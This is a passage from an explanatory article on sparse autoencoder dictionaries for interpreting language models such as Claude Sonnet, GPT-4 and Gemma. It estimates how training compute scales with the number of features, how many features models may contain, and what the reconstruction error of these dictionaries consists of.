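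Peng and colleagues varied the data more systematically. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Depending on the pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in the other. Latents for features common in both collections were the most likely to have a match, as expected if each dictionary picks up what is common in its own data.

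Some of the mismatch comes from the random starting point of training, even when the text is the same. When the researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same text from different starting points, only about 55% of the latents matched. For dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 87% matched.

The same researchers also looked for latents for known categories: 242 word beginnings, 93 countries and continents, and 499 groups of living things. They tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and at every level of these hierarchies, one of the two largest had the highest average F1 score. This agrees with the Sonnet result that larger dictionaries cover more, but the researchers did not calculate a threshold frequency for these categories. They also found that no dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent until the text asked which continent the city was in. The search on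 Sonnet only named concepts, so it could have missed latents for the same reason.

The model's own training data could still set a limit, and Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report signs of one in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, in models with public training data. For each kind, they fitted one linear map from the model's representation of the subject (France) to its representation of the answer (Paris). They then used the map to edit the subject's representation and checked whether the model gave the answer for a different subject.

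In OLMo-7B, this worked more than 90% of the time for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers had appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the threshold was about the same early and late in training, so it is a number of examples, whereas the threshold for Sonnet's dictionaries is a rate that depends on the number of live latents.

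OLMo-7B's training text contained about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 examples amounts to one in 2 billion tokens, which is about 170 times as rare as the 34M dictionary's threshold. If Sonnet learned in a similar way, it would have had clear directions for many concepts that were far too rare for the dictionaries to capture, and the dictionaries would be the main bottleneck. The comparison is loose, because a linear map for a kind of fact is not the same as a direction for one concept, and Anthropic has not said how much text it used to train Sonnet.

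Merullo and colleagues also found a case where a model recalled facts more accurately than its linear structure would suggest. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Editing with the linear map worked 44% of the time. Sonnet's ability to list every London borough could likewise depend partly on something other than a separate direction for each one.

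## What a full dictionary would cost to train

The frequency study suggests that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 11.7 million. They believed they were far from finding all the features in Sonnet's middle layer, and quite likely "orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computation than Anthropic had used to train the model. They called that untenable and said the field had to find significantly more efficient algorithms.

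Anthropic used stronger terms in its announcement, where it said that finding a full set of features with its current techniques would be "cost-prohibitive" because the computation would "vastly exceed" the amount used to train the model. The passage on cost doesn't mention layers, so readers could think the claim is about the middle layer alone, the only one the team had studied. That would be a much stronger claim than the paper's, since covering every layer multiplies the cost by the number of layers.

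The team gave no calculation for either statement and said it had no estimate of how many features there are, so the compute needed to train a full dictionary is unknown. But it is possible to work out how quickly that compute increases with the size of the dictionary, and under what assumptions the two statements hold.

### How the team chose its budgets

The computation needed to train an SAE depends mainly on the number of latents and the number of training steps, and is proportional to their product if everything else stays the same. For example, training 1 million latents for 200,000 steps takes as much computation as training 2 million for 100,000. Each step processes a batch of activations, and the team used each activation only once, so training for more steps also requires more text.

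To find the best way to divide a compute budget between latents and training steps, the team trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two and compared their losses. Anthropic had described this method in April 2024, using a four-layer transformer as a test case. On Sonnet, with the best combination for each budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law in computation, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced the loss by about the same factor. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34M dictionary, but warned that the balance between latents and steps might change at larger budgets.

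The exponent of such a power law determines how much extra computation reduces the error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports two exponents for autoencoders trained on vectors that represent scientific abstracts. The reconstruction error was proportional to C^−0.11 with 16 active latents and to C^−0.16 with 64, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation therefore cut the error by 22% with 16 active latents and by 31% with 64. Halving the error would take about 550 and 76 times the computation, respectively. These exponents may not apply to Sonnet, whose activations are very different, but they show how slowly the error can fall.

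In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a similar power law for autoencoders that OpenAI trained on GPT-4, but they objected to using it to set budgets. A wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily, so comparing errors between widths is not quite fair. Researchers also want an autoencoder for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of training them. Templeton and colleagues likewise considered the loss an imperfect proxy for what they cared about.

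If the best number of latents grows faster than the best number of training steps, then a larger compute budget means less training text per latent. That may be the way to lower the loss with the least compute, but a rare feature may not occur often enough in the text for the autoencoder to learn it.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the number of features

Suppose an autoencoder learns a feature only after its training text has included k examples of it. A feature that occurs once in N tokens then requires about kN tokens of text. On Sonnet, a dictionary with N live latents reached concepts that occur about once in N tokens, so the text has to grow in proportion to N. The cost of processing each token is also proportional to N, because the autoencoder computes every latent for every token. Multiplying the two gives

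$$\text{cost} \propto N \times kN = kN^2$$

Training compute grows with the square of the number of features, so ten times as many features take a hundred times as much compute. The 34M dictionary has 11.7 million live latents. A dictionary with a billion would have about 85.5 times as many, so it would take about 7,300 (85.5²) times as much compute to train if the share of dead latents stayed the same. Neither k nor the size of Sonnet affects this ratio.

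Templeton and colleagues assumed that each latent needs a fixed number of examples, and the evidence for this is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving and found that the amount of text needed grew more slowly than the number of latents n, as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, training compute would grow as n^1.65, and reaching a billion live latents would multiply it by about 1,500 instead of 7,300. But Gao and colleagues said this trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent could learn from would approach zero as the dictionary grew.

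A more recent experiment fits the assumption better. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) varied the number of distinct activations separately from the total amount of training. They trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for up to 1.28 billion tokens. Some runs used only new activations, and others repeated a smaller set up to 128 times. Explained variance rose with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. At the largest training budget, an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of its best result. Each doubling of the number of latents doubled this range, up to 160 to 320 million for about 128,000 latents.

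That is between about 1,200 and 2,400 distinct activations per latent at every width, as expected if each latent needs a fixed number of examples. However, Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, which depends mostly on common features, and did not check when the autoencoders learned particular rare features. Their widest dictionary was also about 90 times smaller than the live part of Anthropic's largest.

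Repeating activations can't supply examples of a feature that is missing from the data. If activations are independent, the probability that a set of U activations contains no example of a feature is (1 − p)^U, where p is the probability that the feature occurs in any one activation. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, a set of a billion activations has a 37% chance of containing no example. Repetition reduces storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in most of these experiments, and it avoids running the language model again. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the autoencoder, because processing an old activation takes just as much as processing a new one.

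### A hypothetical model

The factor of 7,300 compares one dictionary with another. Comparing a dictionary with the model itself requires the model's size, which Anthropic has not disclosed for Sonnet, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, and a residual stream with 8,192 entries, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. For each layer, researchers train an SAE on 100 billion tokens and want it to have a billion latents, all of them alive.

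A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two are for the forward pass, which computes the output, and four are for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. Training the model therefore takes

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (10 \times 10^{12}) = 4.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every entry of the residual stream. The SAE thus needs 12 × width × latents operations per token, where "width" here means the width of the residual stream. For one layer, this comes to

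$$12 \times 8{,}192 \times 10^9 \times 10^{11} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations,}$$

or about 2.3 times the cost of training the model. All 80 layers would cost about 190 times as much as the model.

The multiple is so large because the SAE for one layer has 16.4 trillion weights, almost 19,000 times as many as the layer itself, which has about 875 million. The SAE trains on only a hundredth as much text as the model, which reduces the ratio of training computation to about 190. Producing the activations adds very little because it requires only forward passes. A single run through the text supplies activations for all 80 layers and takes about 0.3% of the computation used to train the model.

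Google's engineers appear to count operations in the same way. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process one batch for an SAE with about 131,000 latents, using 50.8% of their peak capacity. At a peak of about 123 trillion operations per second per chip, this is 2.2 × 10¹³ operations. The 12 × width × latents rule gives 2.3 × 10¹³ for a batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries.

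### Which assumptions matter most

The example uses little text for a dictionary of its size. With 100 billion tokens for a billion latents, there are 100 tokens per latent, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about 100 times. The small-model examples that Anthropic gave in April 2024 used about 6,000 tokens per latent, and Lieberum and colleagues used about 15,000 for their million-latent SAEs. OpenAI used about 2,400 for its 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE and lacked the compute to train it until the error stopped improving. At 2,400 tokens per latent, a billion latents would need 2.4 trillion tokens.

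The table shows how the result changes with this and other assumptions. Each row changes only what it names.

| Hypothetical case | One layer, relative to training the model | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion latents, 100 billion tokens | 2.3 | 190 |
| 2.4 trillion tokens | 56 | 4,500 |
| Only 35% of latents alive, so 2.9 billion in total | 6.7 | 535 |
| Sparse computation, with the largest possible saving | 0.4 | 31 |
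| 100 million latents, 10 billion tokens | 0.02 | 1.9 |

The claim about all layers holds in every row. Even at 100 tokens per latent, training SAEs on all 80 layers would take as much compute as training the model once each SAE had about 73 million live latents. At 2,400 tokens per latent, the threshold is about 15 million, slightly more than Anthropic had already found in one layer of Sonnet. So if the team was right that it was orders of magnitude short of a full dictionary, the paper's claim follows for any model roughly like this one.

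The announcement's wording is harder to support if it refers to one layer. In the first case, training the SAE takes about twice as much compute as training the model, which few people would call vastly more. With sparse computation, it takes less than training the model. For a one-layer SAE to need many times the model's compute, it would have to use more text per latent, have many dead latents, or include well over a billion features.

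The multiples also depend on the model's size and how much data it trained on. If the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, the multiples would be half as large. A bigger model takes more compute to train, which would shrink the multiples if the number of features stayed fixed, but that number probably grows with the model. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error.

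The total for all 80 layers may be higher than necessary because it assumes a separate dictionary for each layer. The layers share one residual stream, so these dictionaries would learn many of the same features repeatedly. Lieberum and colleagues thought that many latents in their own collection probably overlapped. If each feature appeared in ten layers on average, a method that learned it only once might reduce the compute by up to a factor of ten. The first case would still require about 19 times the compute used to train the model.

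### Leaving out the zeros

The factor of 12 comes from six matrix calculations, each taking 2 × width × latents operations. Only the encoder's forward pass has to include every latent, because it determines which latents are active. Inactive latents contribute nothing to the other five calculations, and almost all latents are inactive on any given token.

Gao and colleagues wrote code for graphics processors that works only with the active latents in these later calculations. In theory, this cuts the computation needed for training to as little as a sixth. As expected, the encoder's forward pass took up much of the remaining computation. They also had to split the latents of their largest SAE into 512 parts, spread across many processors, and said that a naive implementation at that size could be ten times slower than theirs.

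A sixfold saving in computation helps, but the amount required still grows with the square of the number of features. Six times as much computation therefore yields only about 2.4 times as many features. To do better, researchers would have to avoid computing every latent for every token, which is why Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both suggested mixture-of-experts designs.

### Paying for dead latents

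Dead latents use compute even though the code is sparse, because the encoder has to calculate each latent's activation to determine whether it is inactive. The compute needed for each token therefore depends on the total number of latents, including the dead ones.

Only 2% of latents in the 1M dictionary were dead, so they wasted little training compute. The 4M dictionary had about 1.5 latents in total for every live one, and the 34M dictionary had about 2.9. A dictionary with only the 34M dictionary's 11.7 million live latents would have taken roughly a third as much compute to train on the same text. Some of the latents counted as dead may have been too rare to fire in the 10-million-token test, in which case this comparison slightly overstates the waste.

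Gao and colleagues showed that autoencoders at this scale can have few dead latents. Up to 90% of the latents in their test autoencoders died without any countermeasures, but only 7% died in OpenAI's largest SAE. They credited two changes. The first was to start each encoder row pointing in the same direction as the matching decoder column, which Anthropic's recipe also did. The second was to add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, which gives dead latents a way to become useful again. This extra term added about 10% to the training compute.

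With only 7% dead latents, a dictionary of about 12.6 million latents would have been enough to match the 34M dictionary's 11.7 million live ones. Even with the extra 10%, training it on the same text would have taken about 2.4 times less compute. By the square law, Anthropic could have used the saved compute to find about 55% more features. But OpenAI used a different type of SAE on a different model, so the same fix might have worked less well on Sonnet. A live latent also isn't necessarily a good one. Gao and colleagues noted that many of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

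If all the latents were alive, training a dictionary with a billion of them would take about 2,500 times as much compute as the 34M dictionary, instead of 7,300 times. The total width would grow only 30-fold, while the amount of training text would still grow 85-fold.

### What Google spent to cover every layer

Google has trained SAEs on every layer of several models, though with far fewer latents per layer than Anthropic used on Sonnet. To train these SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the collection, puts the figure at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding computation by a larger model that helped train that model. Both figures come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations.

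This went into training more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different numbers of active latents. They covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a larger collection, Gemma Scope 2, for the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described the training in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), and Google DeepMind announced the release in a separate publication, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

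| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | 2 | 5 |
| Largest SAEs on every layer | about 131,000 latents | about 260,000 latents |
| SAEs with a million latents | 3 layers of each model | 4 layers of each model |
| Total SAE parameters | hundreds of billions | over 1 trillion |
| Activations or other data stored | about 22 petabytes | about 110 petabytes |
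| Computation | about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training | no total published |

The parameters and stored data of Gemma Scope 2 include those of other tools besides SAEs, some of which cover several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues found that, with ordinary matrix calculations, the computation for these multi-layer tools would grow with the square of the number of layers. Using a version of OpenAI's sparse code made the growth roughly linear. They also shortened training by starting the multi-layer tools from SAEs they had already trained on single layers.

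The computation needed to train a small dictionary can be a misleading guide to what a large one would need. By the rule used above, training an SAE from the 2024 collection with a million latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.2% of the computation used to train the model. Training one with a billion latents, using the same amount of text per latent, would take about 900,000 times as many operations, or around 1,500 times the computation used to train the model.

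Storage is a separate expense because an activation takes up far more space than the token it comes from. For one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations fill about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), and training a single SAE at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations instead of rerunning the model each time they needed them, because they estimated that storage for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than producing them once more. The stored activations let them retrain SAEs with different settings. If they had known all the settings in advance, they could have trained every SAE while the model was running and stored much less.

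In the hypothetical example, 100 billion activations for one layer would fill about 3.3 petabytes at the same precision. All 80 layers would fill about 260 petabytes, less than two and a half times what Google stored for Gemma Scope 2. With 2.4 trillion tokens, all 80 layers would fill more than 6,000 petabytes, though repeating a smaller set of activations could reduce this. Storage could become a serious obstacle, but with 100 billion activations per layer, computation is a much bigger one.

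These costs force researchers to choose between training wide dictionaries and covering many layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls cost a major barrier to using SAEs and notes that it can limit researchers to a subset of layers or models. Google's newer collection covers every layer of Gemma 3, but with only about 260,000 latents per SAE, while Anthropic found 11.7 million live latents in a single layer of Sonnet. If the frequency pattern from Sonnet also held for Gemma 3, Google's dictionaries would represent concepts that occur as rarely as about once in 260,000 tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary could represent concepts about 45 times rarer.

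## Estimates of how many features are missing, and how readers responded

The compute needed to train a full dictionary depends on how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of that number and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. They also wondered whether this was "even the right frame". Others have given figures ranging from 8.5 million to trillions. In October 2026 Peng and colleagues still described the true number as unknown and probably very large.

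### San Francisco's coffee shops

Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, used the Sonnet dictionaries to estimate how many features the model has. In Anthropic's informal research update for July 2024, he wrote that the team had resolved 13 million features, slightly more than the 11.7 million live latents in the paper. The 13 million included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about where streets cross. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. He inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, and that the missing ones are correspondingly rarer in the training text.

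That would be at least 1.3 billion features. If the frequency pattern held that far, this dictionary would have features for concepts that occur about once in 1.3 billion tokens. Such a concept would appear about 7,700 times in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Many small coffee shops are probably mentioned far less often, so even this dictionary might not have features for them.

The estimate may be too high because it extrapolates from one city to the whole dictionary. A neighbourhood has a hundred places in it, but a latent that fires on the word "alone" has nothing comparable beneath it. If only a tenth of the 13 million features had a hundred finer ones beneath them, the total would be about 143 million. The estimate could also be too low, since the dictionary had latents for only some of the neighbourhoods and a neighbourhood can easily have more than a hundred businesses.

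Olah thought the same argument applied to people. Claude knew who he was, but the team was clearly far from finding a "Chris Olah" feature.

### Features too rare to find

Olah also raised the possibility of "memorization features". He compared them to chains that Bricken and colleagues had seen in their small model, in which one feature makes a token likely and that token triggers the next feature. Such a chain could help a model recite a memorised passage, and the chain's features might be active nowhere else. If the passage occurred 100 times in 10 trillion tokens, each feature would be active about once in 100 billion tokens. If the pattern seen in Sonnet held, a dictionary would need about 100 billion live latents to include these features. Olah gave no evidence that Claude has them.

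He suggested that extremely rare features might be the vast majority, although they matter less because the model seldom uses them. Dictionary learning, in his comparison, is a telescope. The earliest experiments could pick out only the brightest stars, which stand for the most common and important features. Better methods reveal fainter ones, but much of the sky may stay out of reach. Olah called these unresolved rare features the "dark matter" of interpretability, after matter that astronomers cannot see but whose influence they can. (*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* uses the phrase differently, for the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained.)

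Olah wrote that without a significant breakthrough, researchers may find it effectively impossible to resolve features rarer than some level. Under the square law, a hundred times as many features would take about 10,000 times as much training compute, which makes his claim plausible. Olah thought the outcome depended on whether someone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient, which he considered very uncertain but not totally impossible. Until then, researchers could try to study the rare features indirectly.

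He was more hopeful in another post in the same update, which discussed the remaining obstacles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Superposition had made it hard even to start on later problems, he wrote, but the remaining ones did not necessarily block each other, so researchers could work on them in parallel.

### Figures without a calculation

Olah had already said in May 2024, the week the Sonnet paper came out, that the largest AI models probably contain billions of features. He was speaking in an interview for a New York Times report, syndicated as Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. His remark doesn't contradict the paper, because Sonnet was only the medium-sized model in its range, but it shows that the head of the team had a rough number in mind when the paper gave none.

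OpenAI gave a higher estimate two weeks later in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work by Gao and colleagues. OpenAI wrote that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features". It had found 16 million in GPT-4 and expected finding the rest to be challenging, even with its improved methods. It did not explain the range, but under the square law, a trillion features would take a million times as much compute as a billion.

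In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that there may be a billion or more concepts "in even a small model". He said that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Sonnet. That figure must include dead latents, because the three dictionaries together had only about 15 million live ones, many of which probably overlapped. If the true total were a billion, 30 million would be 3% of it, but the 11.7 million live latents in the largest dictionary would be only 1.2%.

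Amodei gave no calculation either. By his account, Anthropic's researchers concluded that models probably contain billions of concepts soon after they discovered superposition, before they had used SAEs to look for those concepts. The Sonnet results may therefore have strengthened an existing belief. Superposition explains how a model could have room for billions of features, but the model may not use all that room.

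### Estimates from a model's size

In replies to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by Robert Aizi (2024) on the forum LessWrong, some readers tried to work out how much a model of Sonnet's size could hold. They guessed that Sonnet was about the size of Llama 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and about 8,200 entries in its residual stream.

The first estimate assumes that the number of things a model can represent grows with the square of the width of its residual stream, as theory and experiments suggest. Squaring a width of 8,200 gives about 67 million features. But this rule gives only a rate of growth, so the true number could be several times larger or smaller.

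Another estimate was based on the assumption that the dictionary needs about as many weights as the model. Dividing 70 billion weights by the width of the residual stream gives 8.5 million features, fewer than the number of live latents Anthropic had already found. In the last estimate, if the model had memorised about 6 billion bits and each feature stood for 12 bits, there would be 500 million features. The commenters treated these numbers as guesses, and one thought that 6 billion might be a little high.

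The memory estimate can be used to check the largest figure, a trillion features. Spread over that many features, 6 billion bits would leave less than a hundredth of a bit for each, and still less than one bit if the guess were a hundred times too low. A model of that size therefore could not have memorised a trillion unrelated things. It could still have features that follow from general patterns and need little storage of their own. OpenAI was also writing about frontier models, which may be much larger.

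The table applies the estimates to Sonnet's middle layer, assuming the square law and the same share of dead latents as in the 34M dictionary. Only Olah's argument was about that layer in particular.

| Estimate | Features | Multiple of the 11.7 million live latents | Training compute relative to 34M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenters, from the residual stream | 67 million | 6 | 33 |
| Commenters, from memorised bits | 500 million | 43 | 1,800 |
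| Amodei, lower end | 1 billion | 85 | 7,300 |
| Olah, lower end | 1.3 billion | 111 | 12,000 |
| OpenAI, upper end | 1 trillion | 85,000 | 7.3 billion |

### Knowing a fact without a feature for it

Olah's estimate assumes that Claude has a feature for each thing it can answer questions about. This is doubtful for street intersections. If a city has 50 streets running north to south and 50 running east to west, they cross at 2,500 corners. A model could answer questions about any corner by combining features for the 100 streets, without a separate feature for each corner.

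Coffee shops are a better example for Olah's argument, because a shop's address can't be worked out from its name, so the model has to memorise the connection. But it could do so in its weights, as a rule that maps the words of the name, together with features for "coffee shop" and "San Francisco", to the right neighbourhood. As the model processed the name, its middle layer would represent the shop with a combination of features that no other shop produces, not with a single direction, much as two broad latents could pick out New York City.

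The results of Merullo and colleagues partly support both sides. The linear structure they found in OLMo-7B extended to facts slightly rarer than Olah's estimate implies, so Claude may well have separate directions for many of the things he had in mind. But for the far rarer pairings of stars and constellations, that structure could not account for all of the model's knowledge. Inferring from a model's knowledge of something that it has a feature for it is therefore least reliable for the rarest knowledge, where Olah suspected most of the missing features are.

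The number of features may also depend on how researchers count them. In the same July 2024 update from Anthropic, Olah discussed features with more than one dimension. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between its directions for Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week may form one continuous feature. Counting every direction within it as a separate feature would give infinitely many. A model might likewise represent places in San Francisco as points on a two-dimensional map, which researchers could count as one location feature, two coordinates, or a feature for every place. In that case, there would be no definite total number of features, however good the dictionary was.

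### How readers took the caveats

The press reported the caveats but mostly treated them as limits on good news. On the day the paper came out, Perrigo (2024) wrote in Time, in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, that the millions of features found were nowhere near the true number. Finding them all would take more computing power than training Claude, a process Perrigo said costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Three days later, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted the team's admission that it had no estimate of how many features there are. Axios added that researchers may have to catalogue each model's features separately, so the expense could recur with every new model.

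Some coverage changed the caveats slightly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* contrasted the millions of features identified with billions in the largest models, and attributed the comparison to Anthropic, although the paper gave no total. The New York Times described finding all the features as too costly for all but the richest AI companies, a much milder claim than Anthropic's comparison with the cost of training the model. Time, Axios and the New York Times reported the cost but left out the London boroughs, the clearest example of what was missing.

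In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, Joel Burget (2024) guessed that Sonnet had about 100 layers, in which case covering all of them would mean doing the whole project 100 times. Analysing the results would be expensive too, even if software did most of it. Burget also suggested that SAEs 32 times as wide as the residual stream might take 32 times as much compute as training the model, but called this analysis naive. For the hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, SAEs of that width would take about 5 times as much compute as training the model, if they trained on as much text as it did. Each SAE would have only about 262,000 latents, though, so the set of features would be far less complete than Anthropic had in mind.

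Burget thought that much larger dictionaries could include the missing boroughs but would make the compute problem even worse. An alternative might be to train an SAE to produce particular features that researchers want. In a reply, the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom compared the situation to gene sequencing. The human genome was too expensive for any one group to sequence, and mapping a model's features might also require groups to collaborate.

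Aizi took the gap more seriously, arguing that the paper gave "ample evidence" that current SAEs could not reliably find particular features, let alone all of them. Aizi was concerned with the probability that an SAE finds a given important feature. To check this, Aizi took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for the 1M dictionary and looked for similar ones in its list for the 34M dictionary. Seven had a counterpart, including one for biological weapons, but 15 did not, including latents for phishing and political revolution. Aizi concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, so whether an SAE finds a vital feature might depend on the random starting point of its training.

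The tally is weak evidence for this because it compares two published lists, not the dictionaries themselves. One commenter was 80% confident that the 34M dictionary had latents for at least some of the 15, and Aizi agreed that the list might be incomplete. The conclusion also conflicts with a later theory by Peng and colleagues, who predict that as SAEs trained on the same mix of text get larger, a growing set of features should appear in both a smaller SAE and every larger one.

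The commenters who discussed the figure of 500 million features doubted that larger SAEs would eventually find them all. They did not expect the method to work when features are that sparse. One added that finding every feature would probably take far more latents than researchers were used to.

Another commenter thought that most purposes did not require a huge dictionary. This commenter had helped train an SAE entirely on chess data, and all its features were about chess. Researchers who care about a particular feature could therefore train an SAE on many texts that contain it, which would take much less compute than making the dictionary a thousand times wider. But they would have to know in advance which feature they were looking for.

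## What the dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Olah inferred missing features from what Claude knows about San Francisco. Researchers can also examine what makes up the unexplained error, the part of each activation that an SAE leaves out. If it consists of rare features, a larger dictionary should find them and shrink the error. Otherwise, a larger dictionary will leave the error in place, and the size of the error is a poor guide to how many features are missing.

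### Variance explained and features found

The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, but this doesn't measure the share of features they found, because features contribute very unequally to the variance. A feature's contribution depends on how often it is present and on the square of its strength. Suppose Sonnet's middle layer has 1.3 billion equally strong features, and the nth most common is present on one token in n. Ignoring interference, perfect latents for the 11.7 million most common features would explain about 76% of the variance but cover only 0.9% of the features.

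Shrinkage also lowers the score, because it causes some error even when no latent is missing. Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs, regardless of how many features they had learned or how much compute they used.

Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the right directions. On real activations, their SAEs with nearly random decoder directions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

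Anthropic published a single minimum for all three dictionaries, which doesn't show how much smaller the error was with 34 million latents than with one million. The evidence on how the error changes with the number of latents comes from other models.

### A floor under the error

OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, with about 15 million live latents, is the closest match to Anthropic's largest. Gao and colleagues, who trained it on 40 billion tokens, also fitted a formula for how the error of a fully trained SAE depends on n, the number of latents, and k, the number active on each token. With k set to 128, it comes to

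$$\text{share of variance unexplained} \approx 2.14\, n^{-0.221} + 0.177$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second is a floor of about 18%. By this formula, 16 million latents leave 23% of the variance unexplained and a billion leave 20%. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slowly, from 20% with 32 active to 18% with 128.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct any activation perfectly, but their curves fitted the data much better with one. They suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of which could be unstructured random noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell only as n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^−0.26 for activations of a similar size from GPT-2 small. At those rates, ten times as many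 latents would cut the error by about 9% for noise and 45% for GPT-2. A component whose error shrinks as slowly as that of noise would look like a floor over the range of widths tested so far.

The floor doesn't limit how many features could be missing, because very rare features add little to the error. In the example with 1.3 billion features, 300 million features that each occur once in a billion tokens would account for only about 1.5% of the variance, so adding all of them to a dictionary would barely improve its score.

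The formula suggests that the missing features carry little variance in total. In the same example, going from 16 million latents to a billion would reduce the error by about 21 percentage points, while the formula for GPT-4 gives a reduction of 3 points. If the formula holds at a billion latents, GPT-4's rare features must be fewer, weaker or rarer than the example assumes.

An SAE's reconstruction errors make the model worse at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI listed this among the limitations when it announced the work. A more common score compares the harm to prediction with the harm from setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrusted this score because zeroing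 the residual stream harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Neither figure separates the effect of missing features from the effect of distorting features that the SAE has found.

### Splitting the error

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark studied the error directly. They ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from the Pile. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. (Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own SAEs and suspected that later tokens carry more features.)

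The researchers assume that an activation is a sum of a few features plus a dense part, which no small set of directions can capture. The dense part could be noise or something with a more complicated structure. The error then has three sources:

$$\text{error} = \text{features without a latent} + \text{dense part} + \text{error the SAE introduces}$$

They could not observe these sources separately, so they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation. They called the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

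The toy SAE with latents for "bridge", "San Francisco" and "Korean text" shows why a linear map might pick out missing features. Without its "San Francisco" latent, the SAE reconstructs the activation (1.2, 0.8) as (1.1, 0), so the error is (0.1, 0.8). The second entry of the error is the same as that of the activation, so a linear map can copy it. A linear map can only approximate the first entry, which comes from shrinkage and is 0.1 whenever the "bridge" latent is active, however strongly, and zero when the bridge is absent.

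On the real models, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half. They also fitted a linear probe to predict only the squared length of the error, and it explained between 70% and 95% of the variation, which they summarise as over 90%. The length shows on which tokens the SAE does badly, but predicting the vector gives more information about what is missing.

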